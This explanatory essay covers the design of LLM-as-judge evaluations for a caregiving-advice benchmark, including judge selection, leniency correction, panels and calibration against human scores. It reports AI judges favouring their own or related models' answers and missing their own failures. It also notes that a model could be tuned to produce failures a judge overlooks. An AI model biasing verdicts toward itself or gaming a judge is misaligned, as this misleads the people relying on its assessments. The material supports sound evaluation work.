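| What reviewers could do | Edit, delete and add | Rate only |
| Items edited | 44 of 50 | None |
| Items with additions | 3 of 50 | None |
| Wrote their own version first | No | No |

Developers should also report how many items the reviewers rejected outright. A very low rate of editing or rejection could mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewers barely read them, and the share of planted errors the reviewers caught would help readers tell which.

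Agreement between reviewers is informative only if the reader knows which items it covers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts on which the models disagreed. A developer could therefore report either figure for equally good reviewers, depending on which texts the reviewers saw. The most useful figure would come from reviewers who judged a random sample of items before discussing them or seeing the draft.

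## Choosing the judges and the scoring rules

Once the criteria are settled, the charity has to decide who marks the answers and how to turn verdicts into scores. It should do this before it sees any results, because different reasonable rules can put different models first, and a charity with a favourite could pick the rule that helps that model.

### Leaving out each model's score for itself

Suppose models A, B and C are both the candidates and the judges, and each marks all three sets of answers.

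| Judge | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 74 | 70 |
| B | 72 | 79 | 70 |
| C | 74 | 74 | 77 |

If A is the only judge, A comes first. If the charity instead ignores each model's score for itself and averages the other two scores, B comes first with 74, ahead of A with 73 and C with 70.

Excluding the scores a model gives itself doesn't remove the scores it gives related models. If A and B came from the same developer, the charity would also have to ignore their scores for each other. Only C's scores would then count for A and B, which would tie on 74.

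Exclusion also means that a different set of judges scores each candidate. Suppose judge C is six points stricter with everyone, and so gives 68, 68 and 71. The averages become 70 for A, 71 for B and 70 for C. Candidate C now ties with A only because C's average is the only one that leaves out the strict judge's scores.

If all three judges' scores were averaged, judge C would score every candidate, but a judge's score for itself would count for a third of its own average. This does little harm if every candidate benefits equally, but a model from a small developer with no judge on the panel would not benefit.

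Judges unrelated to any candidate would avoid the whole problem, but they can be hard to find because the models that judge best are often the ones people most want to test.

### Correcting for a strict judge

Centring removes the effect of a judge's general strictness by measuring each score from that judge's average. With the strict judge C, the three judges' averages are 74.7, 73.7 and 69.0. The charity subtracts each judge's average from that judge's scores, then adds the overall average of 72.4 to return to the usual scale. It leaves out the self-awarded scores only after making this adjustment.

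| Rule, with the strict judge C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own scores excluded | 70.0 | 71.0 | 70.0 |
| All scores averaged | 73.3 | 73.7 | 70.3 |
| Centred, then own scores excluded | 71.1 | 71.6 | 68.3 |
| The same, if judge A had given itself 86 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| Strictness estimated without own scores | 71.0 | 71.7 | 68.3 |

Centring puts candidate C back almost three points behind A. Centring assumes that all the judges marked the same answers and that each judge is equally strict with every candidate. If judge C were harsh only towards long answers, subtracting its average would not help the candidates that write them.

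The fourth row shows a less obvious weakness. If judge A raises its score for itself from 80 to 86, its average rises by two points, so centring takes two more points off its scores for B and C. Candidate A then overtakes B, even though the charity never counts A's score for itself. This effect shrinks as the number of candidates grows.

The charity can avoid it by estimating each judge's strictness only from its scores for other models' answers. Judges A and B give candidate C the same score. Judge C scores candidate B six points lower than judge A does, and candidate A four points lower than judge B does. The last row comes from a regression that reconciles these differences and excludes every model's score for itself.

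Neither version can show whether 71 is the right level, because centring uses the average judge as its standard.

### GIM's five judges

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, built a correction of this kind into a benchmark from Meta. Experts wrote its 820 problems, which combine several sorts of reasoning, at a cost of about 11 hours each. They also wrote rubrics for 528 of them, with a median of six criteria. Five models mark every answer: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. The statistical model behind the scores is

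score in logits = a × (θ − b) + γ + error

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, a is how sharply the problem separates strong candidates from weak ones, and γ is the judge's leniency. The five values of γ add up to zero. A logit is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. Working in logits makes a judge's leniency change scores less near 0% and 100%. Gemini 3 Flash, the most lenient judge, has a γ of 0.56, which raises a score of 50% from an average judge to 64%, and a score of 90% to 94%.

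Gemini 3.5 Flash has a γ of −0.30, so a newer model in the same line can be much stricter. A developer who upgrades a judge midway through testing would distort the leaderboard. Without the correction, a candidate marked only by Gemini 3 Flash would appear about 0.7 logits more able than if only Claude Haiku had marked it, on a leaderboard that spans roughly three logits. With the correction, each judge alone ranked all 53 configurations (mostly models at particular thinking levels) within three places of their position under the full panel.

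That is good evidence that the correction works for leniency. But the formula has no term for how a judge treats a particular candidate, so it can't correct self-preference. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemma 4 31B are candidates as well as judges, and three of the five judges come from Google. If those three gave Google's models a bonus, about three-fifths of it would remain in the panel's scores. The judges' similar rankings make a large bonus unlikely, but a difference of three places can matter a lot near the top of the ranking.

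Patel and colleagues suggest that researchers can place a new model on the leaderboard with any one of the calibrated judges. But if the only judge came from the same family as the new model, its full bonus for related models would count in the score. A new Claude model, for example, should not have Claude Haiku as its only judge.

### What a vote among five families changed

A panel of judges can also vote on each criterion. Pombal and colleagues tested this by taking the majority verdict of five judges, the largest from each of five model families. The table compares each judge's self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, with the ratio when the majority's verdicts replace that judge's.

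| Model | IFEval, judging alone | IFEval, panel | LiveCodeBench, judging alone | LiveCodeBench, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

On code, voting significantly reduced the ratio for every model except Qwen. On IFEval's simple instructions, none of the individual changes was significant.

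Favouritism probably doesn't explain all of the remaining 4.18 for GPT-5. GPT-5 has one vote in five, so at least two other judges must have accepted each failure the panel overlooked. The bugs in GPT-5's code may have been hard for any judge to spot. The ratio of 0.41 for Gemma fits this explanation, since its failures were easier to catch. A panel therefore limits the harm one judge can do to a score, but it can still be more lenient towards the best candidates.

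How to choose the panel's members is less clear. Pombal and colleagues say accurate judges contribute most to the reduction, followed by a mix of families, and cite a regression on 2,497 possible panels. But that regression predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio after they vote. Its coefficient for accuracy is also positive, which means that panels of more accurate judges had members with higher self-preference. The regression therefore doesn't support choosing judges by accuracy alone. The charity would do better to test a few panels on criteria for which it already knows the right verdicts.

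### Criteria, scales and head-to-head comparisons

A judge can give a yes or no for each criterion, score the whole answer, or pick the better of two answers. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found significantly more self-preference when judges compared two answers than with either of the other formats. They suggest that a judge can more easily recognise and favour its own answer when it sees that answer beside another model's.

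Head-to-head comparison forces even a judge that would give everyone high scores to choose. But it produces only a ranking, so the charity couldn't apply a 70-point threshold to the result.

In the experiment, the judge showed about as much self-preference when scoring the whole answer as when scoring each criterion separately. But when scoring the whole answer, it saw the full list of criteria and reported what fraction the answer met. Rating advice from 1 to 10 is looser and would leave more room for the judge's taste, so the result is only weak support for doing that.

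Judges also favoured themselves slightly more when they saw one criterion at a time than when they saw the whole list. Separate prompts are also expensive. *GIM* needs more than 4,000 judge calls to mark one run of one configuration. The charity could reasonably put a scenario's four or five criteria in a single prompt, after checking on a small batch that the verdicts stay the same.

A judge using yes-or-no criteria seldom scores its own answer as the winner when it should have lost. When judges wrongly favoured their own answer over a better one on IFEval, they scored the two as tied at least 88% of the time. The error in a single scenario is therefore usually small, but undeserved ties still add up over 200 scenarios.

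### What code can decide

The charity should use a program to score any criterion that a program can check exactly, because a program isn't biased towards particular models. Even the best judges were wrong on about 9% of IFEval's criteria, all of which a program can check.

Some criteria combine something that can be counted with something that must be judged. One problem in *GIM* requires five explanations of the same theorem, for audiences ranging from a child to an expert, each exactly 100 words long. A language model decides whether each explanation has the right length and suits its audience. A program could count the words, leaving the model to judge only whether, for example, a child would understand.

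*InvisibleBench*, the benchmark of AI for carers, uses fixed rules more widely. Software searches each reply for forbidden phrases, such as "you have" followed by a medical condition, and sends less obvious cases to a judge. Madad estimates that the rules find 60% to 70% of violations and reduce judge calls by about 40%.

Code will apply a scoring rule consistently even if the rule is bad. *InvisibleBench* treats advice to ask for a specialist referral as a forbidden treatment recommendation. The charity's advisers might consider the same advice right for a man who gets up five times a night. If model B suggests referrals more often than model A, the rule will favour A even if no judge is biased.

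### Weights and automatic failures

*InvisibleBench* gives 34% of the score to belonging, which covers respect for the carer's circumstances and practical support. Safety gets 20%, memory 16%, and compliance and trauma-informed care 15% each. Applied directly to the published averages for each dimension, these weights put Gemini 2.5 Flash on 67.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63.5. If safety and belonging swapped weights, Claude would lead Gemini by 59.2 to 58.2. (The paper's own totals differ because it rescales the weights when a scenario doesn't test every dimension.)

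The verdicts stay the same in that comparison, so better judges could not settle which ranking is right. The people who understand the consequences of bad advice have to set the weights. Fixed weights prevent a judge from deciding what matters most, but they also magnify any bias in the most heavily weighted verdicts.

An automatic failure is the extreme case, since one verdict overrides all the others. Madad has four: missing an explicit crisis, giving medical advice, giving harmful information, and encouraging emotional dependence on the AI. Any one of them reduces the scenario's score to zero, so warmth and good organisation can't make up for a dangerous answer.

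The published leaderboard doesn't seem to follow this rule. According to the paper, every model except GPT-4o Mini broke the rules on medical advice in most scenarios. Those scenarios should have scored zero, which would put the other three models' averages below 50%. Their published averages run from 65% to 76%, and two are above the 70% pass mark, so a reader who looked only at the averages could mistake two failures for passes.

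Automatic failures also depend on verdicts where self-preference may be strongest. In the HealthBench regression by Pombal and colleagues, communication criteria showed the largest effect, but other criteria showed one too. When a judge marked its own answer instead of another model's, its odds of being too generous rose by an extra 8% (interval 1% to 16%) on negative criteria, which take points away for a fault. For criteria about emergency referrals, the odds rose by a factor about 2.2 times as large as for criteria with no theme (1.2 to 3.9). The factor was 2.1 times as large for global health and 1.5 times as large for complex responses.

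The figure for negative criteria is small, and a vote of models decided which verdicts counted as correct. Nobody has shown that rewording a negative criterion as a positive one would help, since the regression compared different criteria rather than two wordings of the same one. The result for emergencies is more worrying for the charity, because if model A's answer misses a sign that a carer is in danger, A may also miss it when judging that answer.

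*InvisibleBench* may be biased towards Anthropic's models, as Madad acknowledges, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is its only judge and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a candidate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last overall, so any favouritism didn't decide the ranking. But it led on safety, with 44.8% against 27.3% for the next model. For safety, the judge compares each reply with an ideal one written by a model, and the judge is the only model the paper names for this step. An unrelated judge should check the safety result before anyone relies on it.

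### When the judges disagree

Disagreement between judges can reveal a badly worded criterion. Pombal and colleagues found that removing IFEval criteria with low agreement reduced self-preference, and they recommend using agreement to flag problems. However, deleting criteria solely because judges disagree could seriously damage a benchmark.

Suppose five judges apply the advisers' fifth criterion, about the daughter's own situation, to an answer that says, "Look after yourself too, and talk to someone if it gets too much." Three judges pass it and two fail it, so only four of the ten pairs of judges agree. All five agree about whether the answer mentions pain as a possible cause. A rule that drops criteria with less than 70% agreement would keep the pain criterion and delete the fifth, which the advisers consider essential.

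Filtering can also hide the best models' mistakes. On LiveCodeBench, 65% of GPT-5's failed tests involved answers on which the twelve judges were right less than 70% of the time on average, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B. Judges who are right only slightly more often than not will usually disagree, so a filter would probably remove a far larger share of GPT-5's failures than of Gemma's. It would also keep every criterion that all the judges misread in the same way.

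Patel and colleagues have a better approach. They tried their rubrics on several judges and rewrote criteria that repeatedly produced low confidence. But a rewrite can make a criterion easier to apply and less relevant. Their guidelines, for example, replace "clearly formatted to be easy to read" with "uses a bullet-point list". Every judge can apply the new version, but it also gives points to any model that tends to use bullet points. An adviser should confirm that a rewritten criterion still tests what the original was meant to test.

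*GIM* also multiplies each criterion's score by the judge's stated confidence. A pass with 70% confidence earns 0.7 of the mark, but an uncertain fail still earns zero, so doubt can only lower a score. If a judge is more confident about answers in its own style, those answers will lose fewer marks.

The charity could send disputed verdicts to its advisers instead. Three models answering 200 scenarios with five criteria each produce 3,000 verdicts. If the panel splits three to two on 8% of them, the advisers have 240 to settle, which takes four hours at a minute each. The advisers should see the answer and the criterion but not the votes. They should review disputed passes as well as disputed fails, because reviewing fails alone could only raise scores.

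A rule for referring cases to human reviewers also has to be able to trigger. *InvisibleBench* repeats some of its judge's verdicts three or five times and flags a case for human review when confidence is below 0.6. For yes-or-no verdicts, confidence is the share of repeats that agree with the majority. That share is always at least 0.6 with five repeats and 0.67 with three, so the rule would never flag a case for review, even if the repeats split as evenly as possible over whether a reply missed a crisis.

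Even with a higher threshold, asking one judge for the same verdict repeatedly shows only how consistent that judge is. A panel of judges from several model families would reveal more disagreements, but people would still have to check some of the unanimous verdicts to find mistakes the judges share.

### What to publish

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for people who use language models as judges. The questions cover the context, the criteria, the trial stage, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge.

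Several of the framework's reporting recommendations would have exposed the problems above. Developers should report each judge's family, version, settings and date of use, why they chose it, and whether it worked alone, on a panel or with people. They should publish the prompt, explain how they calculated the final score, and show results before averaging. They should also say which judges and prompts they tried, whether they reported those results, and whether they changed the criteria afterwards. Otherwise, a developer could try ten judges and report only the one that favoured its own model.

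Chehbouni and colleagues also ask whose values the criteria reflect and what harm a wrong result could do. For the charity, the answers to these questions should explain the weights and the automatic failures.

None of the 45 questions directly covers whether a judge is related to a candidate. Developers of a benchmark at risk of circularity should disclose this first, along with any scores they excluded. The table applies these points to the two benchmarks.

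| What to disclose | *GIM* | *InvisibleBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Five models from three developers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Overlap with candidates | Two judges are candidates, and others have relatives among them | One candidate is a newer Claude model |
| Scores excluded because of overlap | None | None |
| Form of verdict | 0 to 1 for each criterion, multiplied by confidence | Ratings on five dimensions, plus automatic failures |
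| Correction for leniency | An offset for each judge | None |
| Decided by code | No verdicts | Obvious rule violations and checks on memory |
| Weights | Equal within a rubric | 15% to 34% per dimension |
| Use of low confidence | Experts rewrite the criterion | Flags the case for human review |
| Human check of the judges' scores | None reported | Planned, with 200 answers |

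## Checking and correcting AI scores with human-scored samples

However carefully the charity chooses its judge, it needs people to check the verdicts. Its advisers can score some of the answers, and the charity can use this calibration sample to measure the judge's errors and correct the published scores.

### Drawing the sample

Each candidate answers 200 scenarios with five criteria each, so the judge gives 1,000 verdicts per candidate. Suppose the advisers have time to check 100 verdicts per candidate. The charity should take one criterion from each of 100 answers, because a judge that misreads an answer may get all five criteria wrong, and five such mistakes reveal little more than one. It should choose the answers and criteria at random, because if advisers pick answers that look interesting, the error rates they find may not apply to the rest.

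A simple random sample may include very few of the judge's fails, so the charity can sample passes and fails separately. Suppose the judge gives one candidate 900 passes and 100 fails, and the charity draws 50 of each. The advisers overturn ten of the passes and five of the fails. They have now failed 55 of the sampled answers, and the judge had passed ten of those, or 18%. But each sampled pass represents 18 verdicts, and each sampled fail represents two. With those weights, the judge passed two-thirds of the answers that the advisers would fail. Anyone who stratifies a sample this way has to record the weights.

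The advisers should see the scenario, the answer and the criterion, but not the judge's verdict or the candidate's name. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 looked far more accurate when the people supplying the answer key had seen its labels. Two advisers should score each item separately, so that the charity can check whether the judge agrees with them as often as they agree with each other.

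The scores also have to come from people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) checks AI judges of code quality against 54 labelled directories of code, but human experts scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so the agreement figures mostly measure agreement with a model, as the paper acknowledges.

### What high agreement can hide

The simplest measure is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the advisers agree, but it is misleading when one verdict is rare. If 2% of answers are dangerous, a judge that passes everything agrees with the advisers 98% of the time while missing every dangerous answer.

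Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own pass rate but gave out passes at random. The judge that passes everything would agree 98% of the time by chance too, so its kappa is 0.

Kappa does not detect favouritism, though. Suppose, in another invented case, that models A and B are equally good, and the advisers would pass each on 60% of its criteria. Model A is the judge. Its true-positive rate, the share of the advisers' passes that it also passes, is 0.95 for both models. Its false-positive rate, the share of the advisers' fails that it passes, is 0.20 for its own answers and 0.10 for B's.

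| Measure | B's answers | A's own answers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' pass rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge's pass rate | 61% | 65% | 63% |
| Agreement | 93% | 89% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The judge overlooks its own failures twice as often as B's, but the charity can see this favouritism only by calculating the error rates for each candidate separately. A developer who reported only the last column would show an impressive 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.81.

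### Correcting the pass rates

Once the charity knows the judge's two error rates, it can work back to the pass rate the advisers would have given. The judge's passes come from two sources, answers that deserve to pass and answers that don't:

observed rate = true rate × true-positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

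Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. For A and B, it gives very different results depending on which false-positive rate the charity uses.

| Version | B | A | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rates | 61% | 65% | 4 points |
| Corrected with the pooled false-positive rate, 0.15 | 57.5% | 62.5% | 5 points |
| Corrected with each candidate's own rate | 60% | 60% | None |

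The pooled correction makes the false lead larger. Subtracting the same 15 points from both candidates leaves the gap unchanged, but dividing by 0.80 widens it. This happens whenever the charity applies one pair of error rates to all candidates, because the divisor is always less than 1 unless the judge is perfect. A pooled correction can fix a judge's tendency to score all candidates too high, but it exaggerates any additional bias toward one of them.

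The formula also works only if the judge can distinguish good answers from bad. If a judge passes nearly every failure, as Gemma 3 4B did on IFEval, it passes bad answers almost as often as good ones, so the divisor is close to zero. Small errors in estimating these rates can then change the result greatly, even pushing it outside 0% to 100%.

A judge's error rates may also vary within one candidate's answers, for example if the judge is reliable about tone but not about medication. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into its estimate and offers a stratified version for judges that perform unevenly. The rates can also change over time. If a developer tunes a new version of model C against the charity's judge, that version may produce the kinds of failures the judge overlooks, and last year's error rates would then be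 too low. Each new candidate or judge version therefore needs a fresh human-scored sample.

### Prediction-powered inference

A related method avoids estimating the two error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The charity takes the judge's average on the answers nobody checked, then adjusts it by the average difference between the advisers and the judge on the answers they did check:

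estimate = judge's average on unchecked answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on checked answers

For A, the judge's pass rate on the 900 unchecked verdicts is 65%. Suppose that in the sample of 100, the judge passes 65 and the advisers pass 60. The estimate for A is then 65% minus five points, or 60%. The estimate for B is 61% minus one point, also 60%. Each candidate again needs its own adjustment, because applying the average of three points to both would give A 62% and B 58%, leaving A's false lead at four points.

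The method also gives a margin of error, because the variance of the estimate is the sum of two terms:

variance = variance of the judge's scores ÷ number unchecked + variance of the differences ÷ number checked

For A, this gives 60% plus or minus about 7 points at 95% confidence, if the verdicts are independent. The advisers' 100 scores alone would give plus or minus 10 points. Without the judge, the advisers would need to score about 180 answers to match the precision of the combined estimate.

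That helps, but the margin on the difference between A and B is still about 9 points, so 100 checks per candidate cannot settle which is better when the judge scores them four points apart. A charity that publishes corrected scores without their margins would be replacing a biased ranking with one that is largely noise. The margin also covers only sampling error, not mistakes that advisers share or a rubric that leaves out something essential.

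### How much human work a judge can save

The more closely the judge's scores follow the human ones, the fewer human labels the charity needs. If the judge can score unlimited answers for free and the charity weights the judge's scores optimally, the share of human labels the charity can do without equals the squared correlation between the two sets of scores. For judge A on its own answers, the squared correlation is 0.59, so the charity would need at least 41% of the labels it would need without a judge.

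Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a language-model judge is no more accurate than the model it is assessing, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. If the model gets 90% of questions right and the judge is right about 90% of the model's answers, the judge saves at most 44% of the labels. The savings they found in practice were smaller than the theoretical limit.

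The limit doesn't apply to Judge A, which correctly scores 89% of the criteria for its own answers, while those answers meet only 60% of them. A saving of 59% is therefore possible. Judges can do much better than candidates when the rubric specifies what to look for. The limit is most relevant to new frontier models on questions with right answers, where the judge may be no more accurate than the candidate. Developers often most want to avoid paying experts in these cases.

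Before letting the judge replace its advisers altogether, the charity could run the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025. The standard form, unlike the single-expert version, has at least three people score the same items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge's scores or that person's are closer to the others' scores. The judge gets a small allowance for being cheaper, and passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people.

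This is a sensible standard because it doesn't require a judge to be more consistent than people are. But a judge can pass on the whole sample and still favour its own answers, so the charity would have to run the test separately on each candidate's answers. A judge that agrees with the group more closely than a particular adviser does may also be wrong, especially where that adviser has noticed something the others missed.

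### When the advisers disagree

Some answers have no single correct verdict, although we have assumed one so far. The reply that told the daughter to look after herself too split the judges three to two, and it could split five advisers the same way. The advisers might disagree because some were careless, or because they really differ over how direct an adviser should be.

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran argue in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022) that a majority vote throws away disagreements between raters. They trained models to predict each rater's labels separately. These models did at least as well as models trained on the majority label, and their uncertainty reflected where raters disagreed.

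The charity can record the disagreement by giving this reply a score of 0.6. Prediction-powered inference works with fractions, but the formula based on true and false positives needs every answer to be a pass or a fail. Before recording a fraction, the charity should ask the advisers for their reasons. If two of them misread the criterion, it should reword the criterion, because a score of 0.6 would preserve their mistake.

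Dropping disputed answers would be worse because it would leave only the easy ones. Kappa would rise, and the error rates would no longer apply to the full benchmark.

### RAND's comparison with expert grades

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared AI judges' grades with experts' grades on four benchmarks, covering 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 written answers about biology, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, graded the work in several ways.

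The simplest method, giving the judge the experts' full rubric in a single prompt, worked best. It reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scoring scale compared with baseline AI graders. In some cases it matched or beat non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The comparison with non-experts used only three people on the essays and three on the biology answers, and the report calls it a small, preliminary pilot.

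Two of the weaker methods had a model rework the experts' rubric. In one, a model refined the wording. In the other, OpenAI's o4-mini split the rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm set their weights using synthetic examples. A human reviewer found nothing to change in the new criteria, but grading with them was consistently less accurate than with the simpler approaches. A developer with an expert rubric should therefore test it as written before asking a model to improve it.

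The simple method used the experts' rubrics without tuning, so the experts' grades were a fair test of it. But the figures don't show whether a judge favours models related to it. Students wrote all the essays and a single model, Mistral-7B, wrote all the biology answers, so those two benchmarks had no rival models for a judge to treat differently. Average error also ignores direction, so a judge that marks one model ten points too high and another ten points too low has the same average error for both. Dev, Paskov and colleagues advise benchmark developers to check their own judges against experts, which is good advice if they check each candidate separately.

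### RuleWeaver's audits

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) did check one candidate at a time in *RuleWeaver*. Their benchmark has 96 scenarios that require a model to find and combine the relevant rules from a pool of 200. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the scenarios and their rubrics and was also a candidate. The judge was a related model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

People rescored 48 answers from each of five candidate models, using the same rubrics and without seeing the judge's scores. For GPT-5.5, the team drew 12 answers from each quarter of the 100-point scale, and one person scored them. For the other four, the team ranked each model's answers by the judge's score, drew 12 from each quarter of the ranking, and had two people score them independently. The table shows Pearson correlations.

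| Candidate | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.80 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Yu, Li and colleagues describe this as strong agreement. It is reasonably strong, but the two people agreed with each other much more than the judge agreed with people, so the judge was not as good as a second human rater. The lowest figure is for the model related to the judge, though with only 48 answers that could be chance.

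The audits were well designed to detect favouritism, but correlation is the wrong statistic for it because it is unaffected by any fixed bonus. The average difference between the judge's score and the human score for each candidate would be more useful. If the judge overmarked DeepSeek by 12 points and the others by two, that would be evidence of family bias. A simple average would do for the four candidates sampled by rank, because each quarter of the ranking contains the same number of answers, but the GPT-5.5 sample would need a weighted average.

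Other evidence suggests that any such bias was limited. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came seventh of 11 on scenarios whose rules shared one source and ninth on those with mixed sources. Judges from xAI and Google also ranked the models in much the same order. Like the human audits, these checks relied on DeepSeek's rubrics, so they can't show what the rubrics left out.

### HearsayBench and the need for fresh answers

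*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on advice for people whose options are limited by, for example, a travel ban or an employer who holds their passport. The 400 messages only hint at the limitation, and a good answer has to work within it. The team wrote every message by hand because model-written drafts either stated the limitation outright, hid it too well or described it as an outsider would. People with recent experience of living in the regions concerned correctly recognised the situation in 94.5% of the 200 messages they checked.

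The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as whether the user could act on the advice. Over several rounds, the team compared the judge's scores with those of annotators from the regions and refined the rubric until agreement was high. On the final set of human-scored answers, kappa was 0.81.

Human scores are useful for refining a rubric this way, but the same scores can't then give an unbiased measure of how well the final rubric agrees with people. Suppose ten versions of a rubric each have a true agreement rate of 80%. If a developer tests all ten on the same 50 verdicts and their errors are unrelated, the best will typically score about 88% by luck. Developers who revise a rubric until agreement is high are also selecting partly for luck. An unbiased figure comes from new answers that people score after the last change to the rubric.

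The paper's description of the protocol doesn't show that the final set was new in this sense, or say how large it was. The 0.81 may be accurate, but it is safer to treat it as an upper estimate. HearsayBench's rubric contains many detailed rules, such as capping the comprehension score at 2 for generic answers. If the team added such rules to fix disagreements on particular answers, the rules may work less well on other answers.

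Even a kappa of 0.81 on fresh answers would not rule out favouritism, as the example of the invented judge with the same kappa shows. The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was also a candidate. It ranked itself fourth, 0.11 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.07 behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, another Gemini model. A second judge, GPT-5.5, which was also a candidate, scored a subset of the answers. Its scores were within one point of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 90% of the time, and it ranked the models in that subset in the same order. However, one point is a wide margin when the candidates are a tenth of a point apart.

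The charity could avoid the problem by splitting its sample in advance. For each candidate, it might use 40 of the 100 checks to improve the criteria and the judge's prompt, and set aside the other 60 until both are final. Corrections based on only 60 checks would have wider margins of error, but they would be trustworthy.

### Checks that need no human scores

Some faults in a judge show up without human scoring. The score shouldn't change if the charity adds blank lines to an answer, but it should fall if the charity reverses the advice about sedatives. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs such tests. It changes layout, wording or length, rewrites answers so that they break the rubric, and submits the same answer more than once.

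When the tool was used to test four judges on four benchmarks, no judge was reliable on all four. Changes to layout often reduced reliability more than paraphrasing did. On records of AI agents at work, Claude Opus 4.5 judged 15 of 16 correctly when the tool had edited them to meet the rubric, but only 11 of 16 when it had edited them to violate the rubric. A judge that misses violations this often would be too lenient in a safety benchmark.

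With 10 to 16 items per test, these results are rough. The main figures compare the judge's score with the expected score, not with the score the same judge gave the original. A judge that gives an essay the same wrong score before and after a spacing change therefore fails the spacing test, even though it was consistent. The tests themselves also need human review. People edited 14 of the 16 records that a model was supposed to have made worse.

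Failing a stress test is good evidence against a judge, but passing one is much weaker evidence in its favor. The judge that gave weak Polish legal judgments about 60 marks too many could still have passed a test of whether blank lines change its scores.

Agreement between judges has the same limitation. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) sets out six stages for choosing a judge for an AI coach in dental hygiene. The second to fifth stages look for unusable scores, compare locally run judges with commercial ones, test for family bias, and check whether the choice of coach depends on the judge. These checks revealed real problems, including answers that were cut off and one commercial judge that reported false statements no other judge reported.

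The screening kept a local judge if its agreement with the commercial judges was not detectably different from their agreement with each other. With a small sample, a poor judge can pass because the data are too noisy to reveal the difference. The paper states that finding no difference doesn't establish equivalence. Likewise, its finding that no judge met its criterion for family bias doesn't establish that the judges were free of that bias. In the sixth stage, experts would grade the answers without seeing the judges' scores. Nobody has done this yet, so the study can't show whether any of the judges recognises good dental advice. The earlier stages are still worthwhile because they save experts from spending time on obviously broken judges.

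### Whether calibration can remove circularity

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, reject the idea of calibrating a judge. They define a claim's warrant as the chain of valid inferences connecting it to observations. In their view, one model's opinion of another model's answer is another claim and adds no observation. Treating that opinion as evidence gives the answer unwarranted status, which they call semantic laundering. They conclude that neither a better model nor a calibrated evaluator can remove the circularity.

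Their argument is a valid objection to a benchmark with no human scores. If model A marks its own answers and model C confirms the marks, the charity has judgements from two models but none from an adviser. The objection also applies to the 39 directories that a calibrated model labelled. Those labels may be accurate, but the only expert judgement behind them comes from the 15 directories that people scored.

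The paper's argument fails against calibration with human scores under the paper's own definitions. A step adds warrant if it introduces new observations or new validated rules, and mathematical derivations count as validated rules. An adviser's blind score is a new observation, and the formulas that use a random sample of these scores to estimate results for the whole benchmark are mathematical derivations. The paper's central theorem also assumes a system that accepts any tool's output as an observation. A charity doesn't meet that assumption if it treats the judge's verdicts as predictions and only the advisers' scores as observations.

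Romanchuk and Bondar could answer that an adviser's score is also an interpretation. That is true, and it limits what the charity can claim. The sample is direct evidence of how its advisers would judge the answers, but no amount of scoring by advisers can show whether carers who follow the advice are better off.

Calibration also corrects the average score but not individual verdicts. After correction, the charity may know that A passes about 60% of its criteria, but it still can't tell which of the judge's passes were wrong. If a carer asks whether a particular reply about sedatives is safe, someone qualified has to read it.
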